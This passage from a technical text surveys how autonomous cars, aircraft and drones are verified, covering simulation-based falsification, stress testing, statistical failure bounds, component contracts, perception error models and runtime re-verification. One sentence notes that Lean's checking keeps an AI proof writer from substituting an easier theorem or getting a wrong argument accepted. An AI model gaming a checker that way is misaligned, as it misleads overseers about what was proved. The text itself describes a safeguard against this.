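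Fremont and colleagues tried this on a driving agent in CARLA, an open-source simulator. The agent had to turn right at a junction while another car ran a red light, and to stay more than 5 metres from that car throughout. The program varied the junction, the other car's speed (5 to 12 metres per second) and the moment when the light changed. In 2,000 random runs on each of two maps, the agent failed to keep this distance in about 21% of runs on one map and 17% on the other. It failed most often at junctions with four-lane roads and a turning radius of about 6.5 metres, where both cars tended to merge into the same lane at once. The agent had no perception component, so these failures came from its planning and control alone.

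### Turning the requirement into a score

Random runs work well if a system fails a fifth of the time. For a better system, almost every run passes, and a pass by itself gives no hint about where to look next. Falsification is a guided search for a violation, and it begins by replacing the verdict with a number. Seshia (2021), in *Verified Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, gives the conversion for a requirement of the form "the distance always stays above a limit". For φ it is

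ρ = min over 0 ≤ t ≤ T of (dist(t) − τ).

With τ at 5 metres, a run whose smallest gap is 8 metres scores 3, and one whose smallest gap is 5.2 metres scores 0.2. Both satisfy φ, but the second came much closer to a violation. A negative score means the car broke the requirement. If a formula requires two conditions to hold, its score is the smaller of their two scores. If either condition is enough, its score is the larger.

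An optimiser then searches for scenes that score below zero. One common choice, the cross-entropy method, draws perhaps a hundred scenes, keeps the ten with the lowest scores, shifts the sampling distribution towards them, and repeats. If scenes that combine short gaps with hard braking score low, the next hundred will include more of them.

Dreossi and colleagues used VerifAI in this way on a simulated car that had to steer around a broken-down vehicle behind traffic cones. A neural network estimated the distance to the cones, and the car began to change lanes when the estimate fell below 15 metres. The search could vary the positions and orientations of the objects, the colour of the broken-down vehicle, and the speed and reaction time of the car under test. It found that the network missed the cones when the vehicle behind them was orange, so the car changed lanes too late and crashed.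 Seshia shows another failure from this scenario, in which the network estimated the distance to the cones as 14.5 metres when it was 30. Engineers could retrain the network on such images or redesign the controller to tolerate the error.

The method also works on full driving software. Seshia reports using it on Apollo 3.5, an open-source driving system, in a scenario where the car turns right as a pedestrian crosses. About 2% of 1,294 simulations violated the safety requirement, and the team chose seven scenarios to repeat on a test track. The 2% applies only to the simulated scenarios and doesn't measure how often pedestrians step out like that in traffic.

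A search can miss a failure that exists. If a car brakes too late only within a narrow range of gaps and speeds, and the scores just outside that range indicate a comfortable safety margin, nothing guides the optimiser towards the failure. The planted counterexamples in SoundnessBench show that this is a practical problem. Engineers also cannot assume that a car that passes the hardest tests will pass easier ones. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) finds that this assumption, common in the testing of hardware and real-time systems, generally does not apply to driving software.

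### The likeliest failure

A search that looks only for a low score may return a crash that hardly matters. Any oncoming car could swerve into our lane at the last moment, and no braking system would help. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) therefore searches for the most probable sequence of events that ends in failure.

One way to search for failures in simulation is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The program controls the environment, such as the wind, the sensor errors or the other vehicles, and learns to make the system fail. At each step it receives the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose, so an unlikely gust or swerve lowers its total more than a likely one. At the end of the run it receives a bonus if the system failed, and otherwise loses more points the further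 the run was from a failure. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so if the bonus is large enough, the most likely path to failure earns the highest total.

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, the family of aircraft collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu. The US aviation regulator had given them the software only in compiled form, with its internal state hidden. The learner could still steer each simulation by choosing the seeds for its random-number generator. The same seeds always reproduce the same encounter, so engineers can replay any failure.

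The main experiment simulated 100 encounters between two aircraft with the same system, with starting positions drawn from a statistical model of radar data. Each pilot obeyed the first instruction after 5 seconds and later ones after 3. The learner controlled what the pilots did when they were not obeying an instruction, and it had 2,000 attempts per encounter. In 18 encounters it found a near mid-air collision, meaning that the aircraft were less than 500 feet apart horizontally and 100 feet vertically. In several of these, the aircraft crossed in altitude while a pilot was still reacting, so the aircraft told to climb started its climb from below the other. Others happened only when a pilot first did the opposite of the instruction, which pilots do not normally do. For the remaining 82 encounters, Lee and colleagues cannot tell whether a near mid-air collision was impossible or the search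 missed it.

The 18% is the success rate of the search, not the failure rate of the system. In a separate study of almost six million ordinary simulated encounters, a later version of the software had a near mid-air collision in about 1.7 of every 10,000.

The same technique can compare two versions of a system. Lee and colleagues run both with the same seeds and reward the learner when the new version fails and the old one does not. This suits the retrained camera network from the first section because it searches directly for situations where the update made the network perform worse.

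For years, researchers tested these methods on driving mainly with simple academic planners. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, applied them to a commercial truck planner from Torc Robotics, which supported the work and whose staff co-wrote some of the paper. In the simulation, another vehicle cut in front of the truck, and the simulator added random errors to that vehicle's position as the truck perceived it. The standard deviation of the error along the road was 1 metre plus 2% of the distance to the vehicle. The truck never collided in 2,000 random runs, while a standard academic driver model collided in 40% of its random runs.

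After 1,000 training runs, adaptive stress testing produced collisions in 94.6% of 300 further runs. A second method trains a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to produce error patterns that bring the vehicles close together. It caused 9 collisions in 300 runs. The truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid four of them, and failures of the planner caused the other five.

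The diffusion model produced fewer collisions than the stress test but may have been more informative. The stress test's collisions all followed a similar pattern and needed far less probable errors (an average log-probability of −2,870, against −1,491 for the diffusion model), which is odd for a method designed to find likely failures. The settings are part of the reason, since a smaller penalty for runs without a collision gave likelier collisions but fewer of them. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, had already noticed that the method tends to find unavoidable crashes and repeat the same types, and they changed the reward to counter this. Warner and colleagues add up log-probabilities step by step, which treats the errors at different moments as independent. A real camera that misjudges a distance at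 one moment will probably misjudge it at the next, so long runs of similar errors may be much more common than the model implies.

### What a clean campaign proves

The truck's 2,000 random runs without a collision are evidence too, and we can calculate how much. If a system fails with probability p in each independent run, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Suppose we reject every value of p for which that chance is below δ. The largest value that survives solves (1 − p)^n = δ, so with confidence 1 − δ

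p ≤ 1 − δ^(1/n).

At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and the bound is very close to 3/n. The first section's figure for 3,000 clean runs comes from this formula, and the truck's 2,000 clean runs give a bound of about 0.15%. A bound of one in a million requires about three million clean runs.

| Clean runs | Upper bound on failure probability, 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
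| 3 million | 1 in a million |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion |

Whether that is too many runs depends on the simulator. Warner and colleagues' random runs took about 47 seconds each, on a computer that rents for $1.20 an hour. At that rate, three million runs would cost about $47,000 and take one machine four and a half years, or a thousand machines less than two days. A manufacturer could afford that for one scenario, but three billion runs of the same scenario would cost $47 million.

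The formula holds only if the engineers draw every run independently from the distribution they want to make a claim about and fix the number of runs in advance. These conditions are easy to break. If a failure turns up in run 2,500 and they repair the software, they must restart the count from zero, because the earlier runs tested a different system. If they keep the software and accept the one failure, 3,000 runs support a bound of about 0.16%. If they repeat the whole campaign until one has no failures, the result is very weak evidence, since a system that isn't good enough will still sometimes pass by luck.

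Falsification alone doesn't give such a bound, however long it runs. An optimiser chooses each scene based on earlier ones, so the runs aren't independent or sampled from the traffic the engineers care about. Ten thousand failed attempts to find a crash may well make an engineer more confident, perhaps rightly, but there is no formula that calculates a crash probability from them. Successful attempts don't give a probability either. The truck crashed in almost all of the stress test's runs and in none of the random ones, and the two results are compatible.

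### Estimating rare failures

An upper bound on the failure rate is enough for some purposes, but engineers often want the rate itself, and measuring it by plain sampling takes many runs. Estimating a probability p with a relative error of ε takes roughly 1/(pε²) runs. *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019) gives a figure of ten million runs for a failure rate of one in a thousand and an error of 1%. Plain sampling may need billions of runs for rates near one in a billion, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024).

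Importance sampling deliberately makes failures more common in simulation, then corrects for the change. Engineers draw runs from a distribution q that makes dangerous runs more likely, instead of the realistic distribution p, and weight each failure by p/q. The average of these weights over all runs, counting safe runs as zero, is an unbiased estimate of the failure probability under p, as long as every failure possible under p is also possible under q.

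Suppose the lead driver brakes as hard as possible in one case in 1,000, and engineers raise this to one in two and simulate 10,000 runs. Each run with hard braking has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. If 50 of these runs violate φ and no others do, the estimated probability of failure is 50 × 0.002/10,000, or one in 100,000. Plain sampling would produce one such failure in every 100,000 runs on average.

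The other half of the runs, with gentler braking, have a weight of about 2. A single failure among them would make the estimate 21 times as large. The formula for clean campaigns shows only that gentle braking, with 5,000 clean runs, fails less than 0.06% of the time. The estimate is therefore one in 100,000, but the data alone cannot rule out a rate 60 times as high. Importance sampling is most convincing when engineers have another reason, such as a proof, to believe that the cases they sampled less often are safe. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with guarantees for a finite number of runs, so users at least know how far off a weighted estimate may be.

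O'Kelly and colleagues applied the method to simulated driving on a stretch of Interstate 80 in California, with five other vehicles around the car under test. They counted a run as dangerous if the time to collision (roughly, how long until two vehicles hit each other if neither reacts) fell below a threshold. The cross-entropy method shifted sampling toward scenarios in which other vehicles boxed the car in and those behind it drove 20% faster. This produced up to 18 times as many dangerous runs for the camera-based policy as plain sampling did. At a threshold of 0.22 seconds, the estimated rate of dangerous runs was 5.9 per 100,000 (standard error 1.8) from 50,000 weighted runs and 11.3 per 100,000 (standard error 4.6) from the same number of plain runs. The gain in precision disappeared for less rare events, and at 0.25 seconds plain sampling was more precise.

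For the policy without vision, 1.3 million plain runs provided a check on the result. At a threshold of 0.19 seconds, those runs gave a rate of 133 per 100,000, while importance sampling gave 108, which is too low by about two and a half standard errors. The learning phase had also used 500,000 simulations before the 100,000 that went into the estimate. Importance sampling is still faster, but by less than the count of dangerous runs suggests, and an estimate that is too low makes the policy look safer than it is.

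Long runs make this harder, because the weight of a run is the product of the weights at every step. A weight of 1.2 at each of 50 steps gives the run a weight of about 9,000, so one run can dominate the estimate. Delecki and colleagues reduce the problem by learning how to disturb the system at each step based on its current state, and they report more accurate estimates than the usual methods on four test systems.

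Subset simulation is another way to reach rare events, by splitting each one into a chain of less rare events. If the gap falls below 20 metres in a tenth of runs, below 10 metres in a tenth of those, and below 5 metres in a tenth of those, the failure rate is one in a thousand, but each stage only involves estimating a probability of one in ten. Practitioners interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (2026) already use similar techniques and see the number of quantities that can vary in a scenario as the main limitation.

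### Scenarios and simulators from learned models

Somebody still has to decide which scenarios to write. Dreossi and colleagues wrote one by hand to recreate a 2017 accident in Tempe, Arizona, where a driver turning left hit an autonomous car hidden behind two lanes of stopped traffic. They then varied the starting positions to see how early a warning from the junction would have had to arrive. Language models can do much of this writing. TARGET uses one to turn traffic rules into scenarios that a simulator can run, and SAFE does the same with accident reports.

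Zheng and colleagues would use language models as assistants for such work, and independently check the output wherever correctness can be defined formally. A program can easily confirm that a scenario has valid syntax and that at least one scene satisfies all its conditions. Confirming that the scenario tests the rule it came from is harder, and a scenario based on a misreading of the rule will run just as smoothly. Generated scenarios also come without reliable estimates of how likely they are. Accident reports, for example, describe crashes and leave out uneventful journeys, so scenarios built from them are useful for finding failures but are a poor basis for estimating the failure rate.

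Learned models can also replace parts of the simulator. O'Kelly and colleagues trained networks on recorded highway traffic to imitate human drivers, and used them to control the other vehicles. An estimated crash probability is meaningful only if the simulated traffic is realistic, and hand-written driver models rarely are. But the search could also change the networks' weights to make the drivers more dangerous, so the researchers had to limit it to small changes that kept the driving reasonably human.

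World models are networks that generate the next camera images from the previous ones and the car's actions, so developers do not have to build each street by hand. Simulator errors would be a bigger problem with these models. An optimiser that looks for low scores will find mistakes in the simulator as readily as mistakes in the car, and a learned simulator is most likely to be wrong about events that are rare in its training data, including most crashes. If a generated lead car vanishes for half a second, the camera network will miss it, and engineers will have to work out whether the world model or the camera network failed.

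## Combining proofs and simulation component by component

Proof suits the braking car's controller, and simulation suits its camera network. Engineers who test the whole car in simulation ignore this difference and use as many runs to test a simple braking rule as to test the camera's performance at dusk.

Engineers could instead divide the system into components, prove what they can, simulate the rest and combine the results. Vin and colleagues point out that civil aviation and defence already mix kinds of evidence in an assurance case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Combining the results is the difficult part. If a car's camera is accurate in 97% of cases and its controller has been proved correct, it isn't obvious what we can conclude about the car as a whole.

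Dividing a system also helps with searching for failures. *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) describes how Dreossi and colleagues replaced the camera network with a simple function and worked out in which situations a wrong detection would make a safe run unsafe. They then searched only those situations for images that fool the real network. The method found failures in driving systems whose networks have hundreds of millions of parameters.

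### Contracts and their arithmetic

A contract pairs an assumption A about a component's inputs or surroundings with a guarantee G about its outputs. A radar's contract might assume that the vehicle ahead is at least 1.8 metres wide and guarantee a distance reading within 0.1 metres of the truth. A run satisfies the contract if A implies G. A motorcycle is narrower than 1.8 metres, which makes A false, so the radar satisfies its contract whatever distance it reports. Motorcycles therefore need separate treatment.

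Contracts also avoid the problem of specifying perception in terms of pixels. The radar's guarantee only compares the reported distance with the true distance, which a simulator records.

Engineers combine contracts with a few operators. Refinement replaces a contract with a weaker one. In symbols, C₁ refines C₂ if, in every run,

A₂ ⇒ A₁ and (A₁ ⇒ G₁) ⇒ (A₂ ⇒ G₂).

The radar contract above refines a weaker one that guarantees only 0.2 metres, and only for cars at least 2 metres wide. Any probability established for the stronger contract also applies to the weaker one.

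Composition joins the contracts of different components into a contract for the larger part they form. Suppose one contract holds with probability at least 0.99 and another with at least 0.97. They fail in at most 1% and 3% of runs. In the worst case they never fail in the same run, so at least one fails in 4% of runs, and both hold with probability at least

0.99 + 0.97 − 1 = 0.96.

This rule doesn't assume that failures are independent, which matters because heavy rain can affect the camera and the brakes at once. However, the bound weakens with every uncertain component, so twenty components that each meet their contract with probability 0.99 give a bound of only 0.80. A proved contract has probability 1 and doesn't lower the bound.

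Each of these probabilities comes with a confidence, because a test campaign can miss failures by luck. If two bounds are each correct with 99.9% confidence and the evidence for them is independent, both are correct with 99.8% confidence (0.999 × 0.999). Vin and colleagues state this independence as an assumption. It matters little here, because adding the two chances of error, as in the previous calculation, also gives 99.8% confidence without it. The two probabilities must also refer to the same distribution of runs, which is a more demanding condition. Engineers cannot add a supplier's brake result from a dry track to a camera result from winter traffic.

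Merging combines two contracts for the same component. A strong merge assumes both assumptions and delivers both guarantees. Vin and colleagues add a weak merge, which needs only one of the assumptions to hold and delivers at least one of the guarantees. It suits a component that somebody has proved correct in some conditions and tested in the others. If the proof covers 35% of cases and the component passes 93% of the rest, it is correct with probability

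0.35 × 1 + 0.65 × 0.93 = 0.9545.

Vin and colleagues prove that each rule is sound, meaning that if the input bounds are correct, the combined bound is correct at the stated confidence.

### The braking car in parts

ScenicProver, the tool that Vin and colleagues built on the scenario language Scenic, applies these rules to an emergency braking system. The requirement is φ with a minimum gap of 5 metres. A radar, a laser and a camera each estimate the distance to the car ahead, and a filter passes on the median estimate.

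| Part | Guarantee | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Radar | Distance within 0.1 m if the lead car is at least 1.8 m wide | Assumed, from the manufacturer |
| Laser | Distance within 0.1 m without rain or snow | Assumed, from the manufacturer |
| Median filter | Outputs the middle reading | Proved |
| Perception in other conditions | Distance within 0.1 m | 8 hours of simulation |
| Speedometer | Correct speed | Assumed |
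| Controller | Full braking when the reported distance falls to a threshold | Proved |
| Brakes | Full braking cuts the speed by a fixed amount per time step, or to zero | Assumed, 99% probability at 99.9% confidence |

The camera has no guarantee, but in good conditions it doesn't need one. The median of three numbers always lies between any two of them, so if the radar and the laser are both within 0.1 metres of the true value, the median is too, even if the camera reports 500 metres. Simulation is necessary only in the roughly 65% of scenes where the radar's or the laser's guarantee doesn't hold.

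These guarantees must still be combined into a proof that the gap stays above 5 metres. Vin and colleagues did this in Lean 4, a proof assistant, which is a program that checks every step of a proof. They wrote the proof by hand because it involves products of variables and rounding to whole time steps, and no algorithm can settle every question in this kind of arithmetic. The theorem also assumes that the car starts from rest, that neither car exceeds 5.4 metres per second (about 19 km/h), and that the lead car never slows down faster than the following car can. The proof therefore covers car-park speeds but not the 80 km/h used in the earlier calculation.

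After 8 hours of simulation, the lower bound for perception was 95.59%. Composing it with the brakes gives

95.59% + 99.00% − 100% = 94.59%

at 99.8% confidence. For comparison, Vin and colleagues spent the same 8 hours testing perception in all conditions and obtained 92.55%, or 91.55% after composition. They call this testing the system as a monolith, although the comparison reused the same proofs and the same assumption about the brakes.

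The improvement of three percentage points is less convincing than it looks. Perception failed in 220 of 3,594 valid runs (6.1%) in the tests over all conditions, and in 197 of 3,643 (5.4%) in the tests outside the guaranteed conditions. But if perception never fails inside the guaranteed conditions, as the proof requires, leaving those cases out should have raised the failure rate to about 9%. The gap between 5.4% and 9% is around five standard errors, too large to be chance. Perhaps the simulated sensors sometimes break the assumed guarantees, or perhaps the two campaigns differed in some other way. ScenicProver also counted another 1,876 scenes as passes without running them. If the failure rates had been consistent, those extra passes would have tightened the bound by only about a third of a percentage point. Vin and colleagues also report that 15 minutes of the divided analysis gave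 a stronger bound than 8 hours of the undivided analysis, but that result depends on the same discrepancy.

In their second example, which gives a cleaner comparison, a simulated drone flies along a wall in wind and must stay more than a metre from the wall and the ground. It estimates its position in two ways, from satellites and from camera images combined with motion sensors. The analysis again assumes accuracy, here that both estimates are within 0.3 metres when satellite reception is good and the wind is light. The proof covers 53% of scenes. Simulation alone gave 1,752 clean runs and a bound of 99.61%. The divided analysis simulated 1,738 scenes and counted 1,980 more as clean because the proof covered them, which raised the bound to 99.81%. No simulation failed in either case, so both bounds use the formula for clean runs, at 99.9% confidence.

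So the proof halved the largest failure rate consistent with the evidence, from 0.39% to 0.19%. This is the expected gain, because proving a share s of the cases multiplies the effective test budget by 1/(1 − s). Proving half the cases helps as much as doubling the number of computers running tests, and proving 99% helps as much as using a hundred times as many. Coverage of 99% could be realistic where most journeys take place in good conditions.

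The drone's proofs also took much less labour. Anthropic's Claude Code wrote them in a few minutes, whereas Vin and colleagues took a long time to write the braking proofs by hand, even though the two examples are similarly complex. ScenicProver generates the statements to be proved directly from the contracts, and Lean rejects any proof with a faulty step, so the AI cannot substitute an easier theorem or get a wrong argument accepted. The AI-written verifier vibecheck has no such safeguard. Lean cannot check whether a contract is realistic, though, and the manufacturers' guarantees are still assumptions.

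Vin and colleagues acknowledge that both examples are simplified. The braking car's "camera" is simulated as the true distance plus a little random noise, so the example contains no neural network. The bounds apply to the simulated system, and the paper leaves the difference between simulation and reality to later work. The examples do show that the bookkeeping works, and that a reader can trace each system-level number back to the tests, proofs and assumptions behind it. Being able to trace the numbers also makes the discrepancy in the braking results visible.

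### Replacing the camera with its error rates

ScenicProver's proofs avoid the camera by relying on other sensors, but a proof about a system that steers by camera alone has to include the camera. One option is to model the optics. Mitra and colleagues describe a method that calculates every image a camera could take from a given set of positions in an artificial world built from triangles. The analysis took around an hour for a world with about 800 triangle edges, far fewer than a real street would need.

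Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) avoid images altogether in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*. They study TaxiNet, a network Boeing developed for an experimental system that keeps aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. TaxiNet estimates from each camera image the aircraft's distance from the line and its angle to it. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and within 35 degrees of the line's direction.

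They sorted positions into five categories and headings into three, then ran the network on 11,108 labelled images and counted its mistakes. The result for headings was:

| True heading | Images | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 2,101 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 1,972 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

This table and a similar one for position replace the camera and the network. At each step, the model draws an estimate using the probabilities in the tables, the controller steers the aircraft straight or turns it, and simple equations determine the aircraft's next category. The loop becomes a Markov chain, a system that moves between a finite number of states with known probabilities. The program PRISM can calculate the probability that such a chain ever reaches a given state.

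The published model is small enough to follow by hand. Suppose an aircraft is on the line and pointing straight. The controller turns it right with a probability of 27%, mostly because the network wrongly estimates that it points left. The aircraft is then to the right of the line and pointing right. The controller turns it right again with a probability of 3.7%, usually after another wrong estimate of the heading. In the model, a second turn to the same side breaks the 35-degree limit, so the chance of leaving the limits this way within two steps is 0.27 × 0.037, or about 1%. PRISM adds up the probabilities of all such paths, which took less than a tenth of a second for 30 steps.

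The network's size makes no difference to this calculation, since a network with a billion parameters would produce a table of the same shape. The calculation also gives a probability for the whole aircraft, which is more useful to engineers than the network's accuracy. For example, it shows that confusing right with left is dangerous under this controller, while many other mistakes only cause a needless correction.

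Păsăreanu and colleagues then added a run-time guard that checks the network's internal values for patterns associated with large errors. Of the 11,108 images, 82.1% passed. Accuracy on headings was 70% for all images and 76% for those that passed. If an image fails, the system takes another, and after too many failures in a row it stops the aircraft. The guard lowered the calculated probability of the aircraft leaving the taxiway.

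Replacing the camera with a table loses a good deal of information. The model draws a fresh estimate at every step, so it treats successive errors as independent, as the truck simulations did. This affects the guard too, because the model gives three failures in a row a probability of 0.179³, or 0.6%, whereas an aircraft facing a low sun might fail every time. The percentages are also only estimates, and when Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals to account for this, they could not get beyond four steps within two hours. They also assume that the images are representative and that their distribution never changes.

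That last assumption strongly affects the results. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) separated bright images from dark ones. TaxiNet estimated the heading category correctly in 91.25% of the bright images and 53.87% of the dark ones. For an aircraft that very probably starts on the line and pointing straight, the worst-case probability of an error within 40 steps was 3.0% in bright light and 55.1% in the dark. A single table for all the images gave 30.7%, which overstates the risk in bright light about tenfold and understates it by almost half in the dark.

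With a table for each condition, engineers can also deal with conditions that change in an unknown order. Suppose an aircraft that starts a stretch of taxiway in an acceptable state has an error with probability at most ε, whatever the light, and otherwise ends the stretch in an acceptable state. Watson and colleagues prove that over k stretches, in any order, the probability of an error is at most

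1 − (1 − ε)^k.

For ten stretches with ε at 1%, the bound is 9.6%. It is cautious because it treats every stretch as if it took place in the worst light. It covers only conditions for which somebody has collected images, so tables for bright and dark conditions don't include an error rate for fog.

### Bounding the camera's error

A perception contract replaces the network with a set of permitted estimates. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) defines it as a map M from each true state s to a set M(s). Two conditions must hold. Conformance requires the network's estimate to lie in M(s) in every environment the contract covers. Correctness requires the system to stay safe whichever estimates in M(s) it receives.

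The car travelling at 80 km/h has to start braking at least 30 metres from a stationary car. Suppose tests show that the camera's distance estimates are never off by more than 10%. Then M(s) contains every estimate from 0.9 to 1.1 times the true distance. In the worst case, the camera reports 33 metres when the true distance is 30. Ignoring delays, a controller that brakes as soon as the estimate falls to 33 metres is therefore safe for every estimate the contract permits. However, it sometimes brakes earlier than necessary, because an estimate of 33 metres can also mean a true distance of almost 37.

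Once M has replaced the network, the correctness proof contains no images or learned weights, so engineers can use decades of methods for control systems. Mitra and colleagues explain that a single error bound, such as a fixed percentage, becomes too restrictive when the environment varies a lot, so researchers use algorithms to build a contract M that is tight in some states and loose in others. Some of these algorithms consider only contracts that make the system provably safe, and choose the one that fits the most recorded estimates.

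If no contract works for all conditions, engineers can shrink the set of conditions until one does. In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) used this kind of refinement on an aircraft that lands by camera and a drone that flies through a series of gates. They found conditions under which the aircraft can land safely and others, such as a low sun, that may make the landing unsafe. Engineers can therefore derive the operational design domain from the analysis instead of guessing it in advance.

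The weakness of this approach is conformance, which a neural network verifier can't prove because M relates an estimate to the true state of the world, which isn't an input to the network. Engineers can only check the contract against labelled images. Even if 10,000 images conform, the next one may not, and the safety proof then doesn't apply at that moment. Watson and colleagues object that such contracts also don't measure the risk when an estimate falls outside them. An error table can express occasional large mistakes as a probability, while a contract must either permit them, which may make the proof impossible, or exclude them, in which case the proof doesn't cover them. However, a contract handles persistent errors better, because the correctness proof allows for the worst permitted error at every step and so doesn't require successive errors to be independent.

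The car also can't check the contract while driving, because M(s) depends on the true distance, which the car doesn't know. Researchers have therefore tried reversing the map. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) learns a map from an estimate to its likely error, so that the controller can allow for it. Păsăreanu, Mangal and Gopinath (2024), in *Compositional Verification and Run-time Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, start from the safety requirement instead and derive the conditions the network's outputs must meet for the system to stay safe. They then use a monitor, software that checks the outputs against these conditions during operation. As Mitra and colleagues explain, such a monitor has access only to the estimates, so its rules can refer only to them. A different approach, conformal prediction, attaches a statistical error bound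 to each estimate.

### Keeping large models outside the trusted core

Zheng and colleagues want to extend this way of dividing systems to cars, drones and robots that use foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data, such as language models and models that interpret images. In their research agenda, they argue that engineers should concentrate on the parts of the system they can check instead of trying to prove the whole model correct. The rest of the system should keep the machine safe even when the model is wrong. The model then stays outside what security researchers call the trusted computing base, the part that has to work correctly for a guarantee to hold.

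For tasks such as writing specifications, programs and proofs, they recommend a cycle of proposing, verifying and refining. The model proposes a result and an independent checker tests it. If the check fails, the model receives the counterexample or the failed proof step and tries again. In the work on the drone, Claude Code proposed results and Lean checked them. Older precedents include translation validation, in which a program checks each output of a compiler against its source, so nobody has to prove the compiler itself correct.

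Inside the vehicle, the model would turn camera images into an explicit description of the scene, with objects, positions and relations that other software can reason about. If the model labels an object a pedestrian, the contract at this interface would also require it to supply the evidence for that label, how uncertain the label is, when and where it applies, and in what conditions to trust it. The model would also have to be able to output "unknown". Conventional software would then plan over this description within verified constraints, and a simpler verified controller would take over when the assumptions fail. Zheng and colleagues add that engineers may not need to verify the whole vehicle again after an update if the new component meets the same contracts.

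This is a research programme, supported by separate systems that each cover part of it. The principle is sound where an independent check exists. Lean can check a proof, and a solver can often check whether a safety rule follows from a contract. But a generated specification, like a generated scenario, can pass every formal check and still miss what people wanted, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge. Similarly, if the model leaves a pedestrian out of its description of the scene, the description may still satisfy every rule of the interface, and a correct planner will drive on. Zheng and colleagues list the faithfulness of such descriptions as an open problem, along with how to combine different kinds of evidence into one argument.

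## Verifying again while the system runs

The error tables, distance bounds and brake ratings in these analyses come from measurements made before the car goes on the road, when nobody knows how much fog it will meet. If engineers put foggy-weather numbers into the model, the proof holds in fog, but the car has to drive slowly even on clear days. If they use clear-weather numbers, the proof stops applying when fog arrives. A car that measured its own error rates as it drove, and checked the requirement again with the latest figures, could slow down only when conditions required it.

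In *Self-Adaptive Software Needs Quantitative Verification at Runtime*, Calinescu, Ghezzi and colleagues (2012) argue that self-adaptive software should itself repeat its verification while it runs. They call the method quantitative verification because the requirements concern probabilities, times and costs. They argue that assumptions about an environment fail either because engineers knew too little when they built the system or because the environment varies while the system runs. Developers usually respond by changing the software, testing it again and releasing a new version, but that doesn't work for a system that has to run continuously and react at once.

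### Working out the formula in advance

Their example is a medical-assistance program that analyses a patient's data and then changes the drug, raises an alarm or does nothing. Outside suppliers provide the analysis and the alarm, and both services sometimes fail. The model is a Markov chain with unknown failure rates, x for the alarm and y for the analysis. An analysis that works leads to an alarm in 12% of cases, so the probability that a request for analysis ends in a failed alarm is

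P = (1 − y) × 0.12 × x.

P must stay at or below 0.5%. With the design-time values, x = 4% and y = 0.15%, P is 0.479%, which only just passes. If x rises to 4.2%, P becomes 0.503% and the program must respond, for example by switching to another supplier's alarm.

A model checker derives the formula once, before deployment, which takes about as much computation as an ordinary verification. Each later check only requires putting new numbers into the formula, and Calinescu and colleagues describe the computation this takes as negligible whatever the size of the system. The check can also give early warning. When an alarm that a patient requested by hand fails, the estimate of x goes up, and P may exceed its limit before any alarm from the analysis has failed.

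The formula also shows which failure rate deserves the most attention. Near the design-time values, a small increase in x changes P about 25 times as much as the same increase in y. Filieri, Tamburrelli and Ghezzi combine verification and sensitivity analysis in this way in *Supporting self-adaptation via quantitative verification and sensitivity analysis at run time*.

The numbers themselves come from Bayesian estimation, which mixes an initial guess with what the system observes. If the guess is p₀, and engineers trust it as much as n₀ observations, then after k events in n observations the estimate is

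(n₀p₀ + k) / (n₀ + n).

Suppose the car's detector misses an obstacle with probability q on each try, and has two independent tries before it is too late to brake. The formula for the probability of missing both times is q². If the requirement is that this probability be at most 1%, the car passes as long as q is at most 10%.

| Conditions | q | Tries | Miss rate | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
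| Clear weather | 8% | 2 | 0.64% | Met |
| Fog | 15% | 2 | 2.25% | Violated |
| Fog, at lower speed | 15% | 3 | 0.34% | Met |

Slowing down gives the detector time for another try, which brings the miss rate back under the limit.

How soon the car slows down depends on n₀. If the design-time figure of 8% counts as 100 observations, the estimate reaches 10% after about 40 tries in fog. If it counts as 1,000, this takes about 400 tries. Hours of driving in clear weather have the same effect as a large n₀, so the car has to give old observations less weight. But if it relies on only the last 100 tries, it will react to random variation. A detector with a true miss rate of 8% misses more than 10 times in 100 tries about 18% of the time.

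A car usually records a missed obstacle later, when it detects the same obstacle from closer or when another sensor picks it up. An obstacle that no sensor ever detects leaves no record, so the estimate of q comes out too low.

*Leveraging System-Level Observations to Inform Bayesian Learning of Model Parameters* (Gerasimou and Zhao, 2026) addresses the initial guess at a model's parameters, since a bad guess can distort everything calculated from it. Experts rarely know the probability of a single step in a Markov chain. They are more likely to know, for example, that 80% of the last 200 missions succeeded. The paper's tool, EPIK, searches for step probabilities that would produce the results the experts have seen, and later updates start from those probabilities.

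### When misses come together

The calculation that allows the car to continue at lower speed assumes that tries are independent, but in fog they may well not be. Suppose that in 10% of encounters the fog is so thick that the detector always misses, and in the other 90% it misses with probability 5.6% on each try. The average miss rate is still 15%, so the monitor estimates q correctly. But the chance of missing twice is 10.3%, and a third try lowers it only to 10.0%. After the car slows down, the calculated miss rate is 0.34%, which meets the requirement, but the true rate is about thirty times as high.

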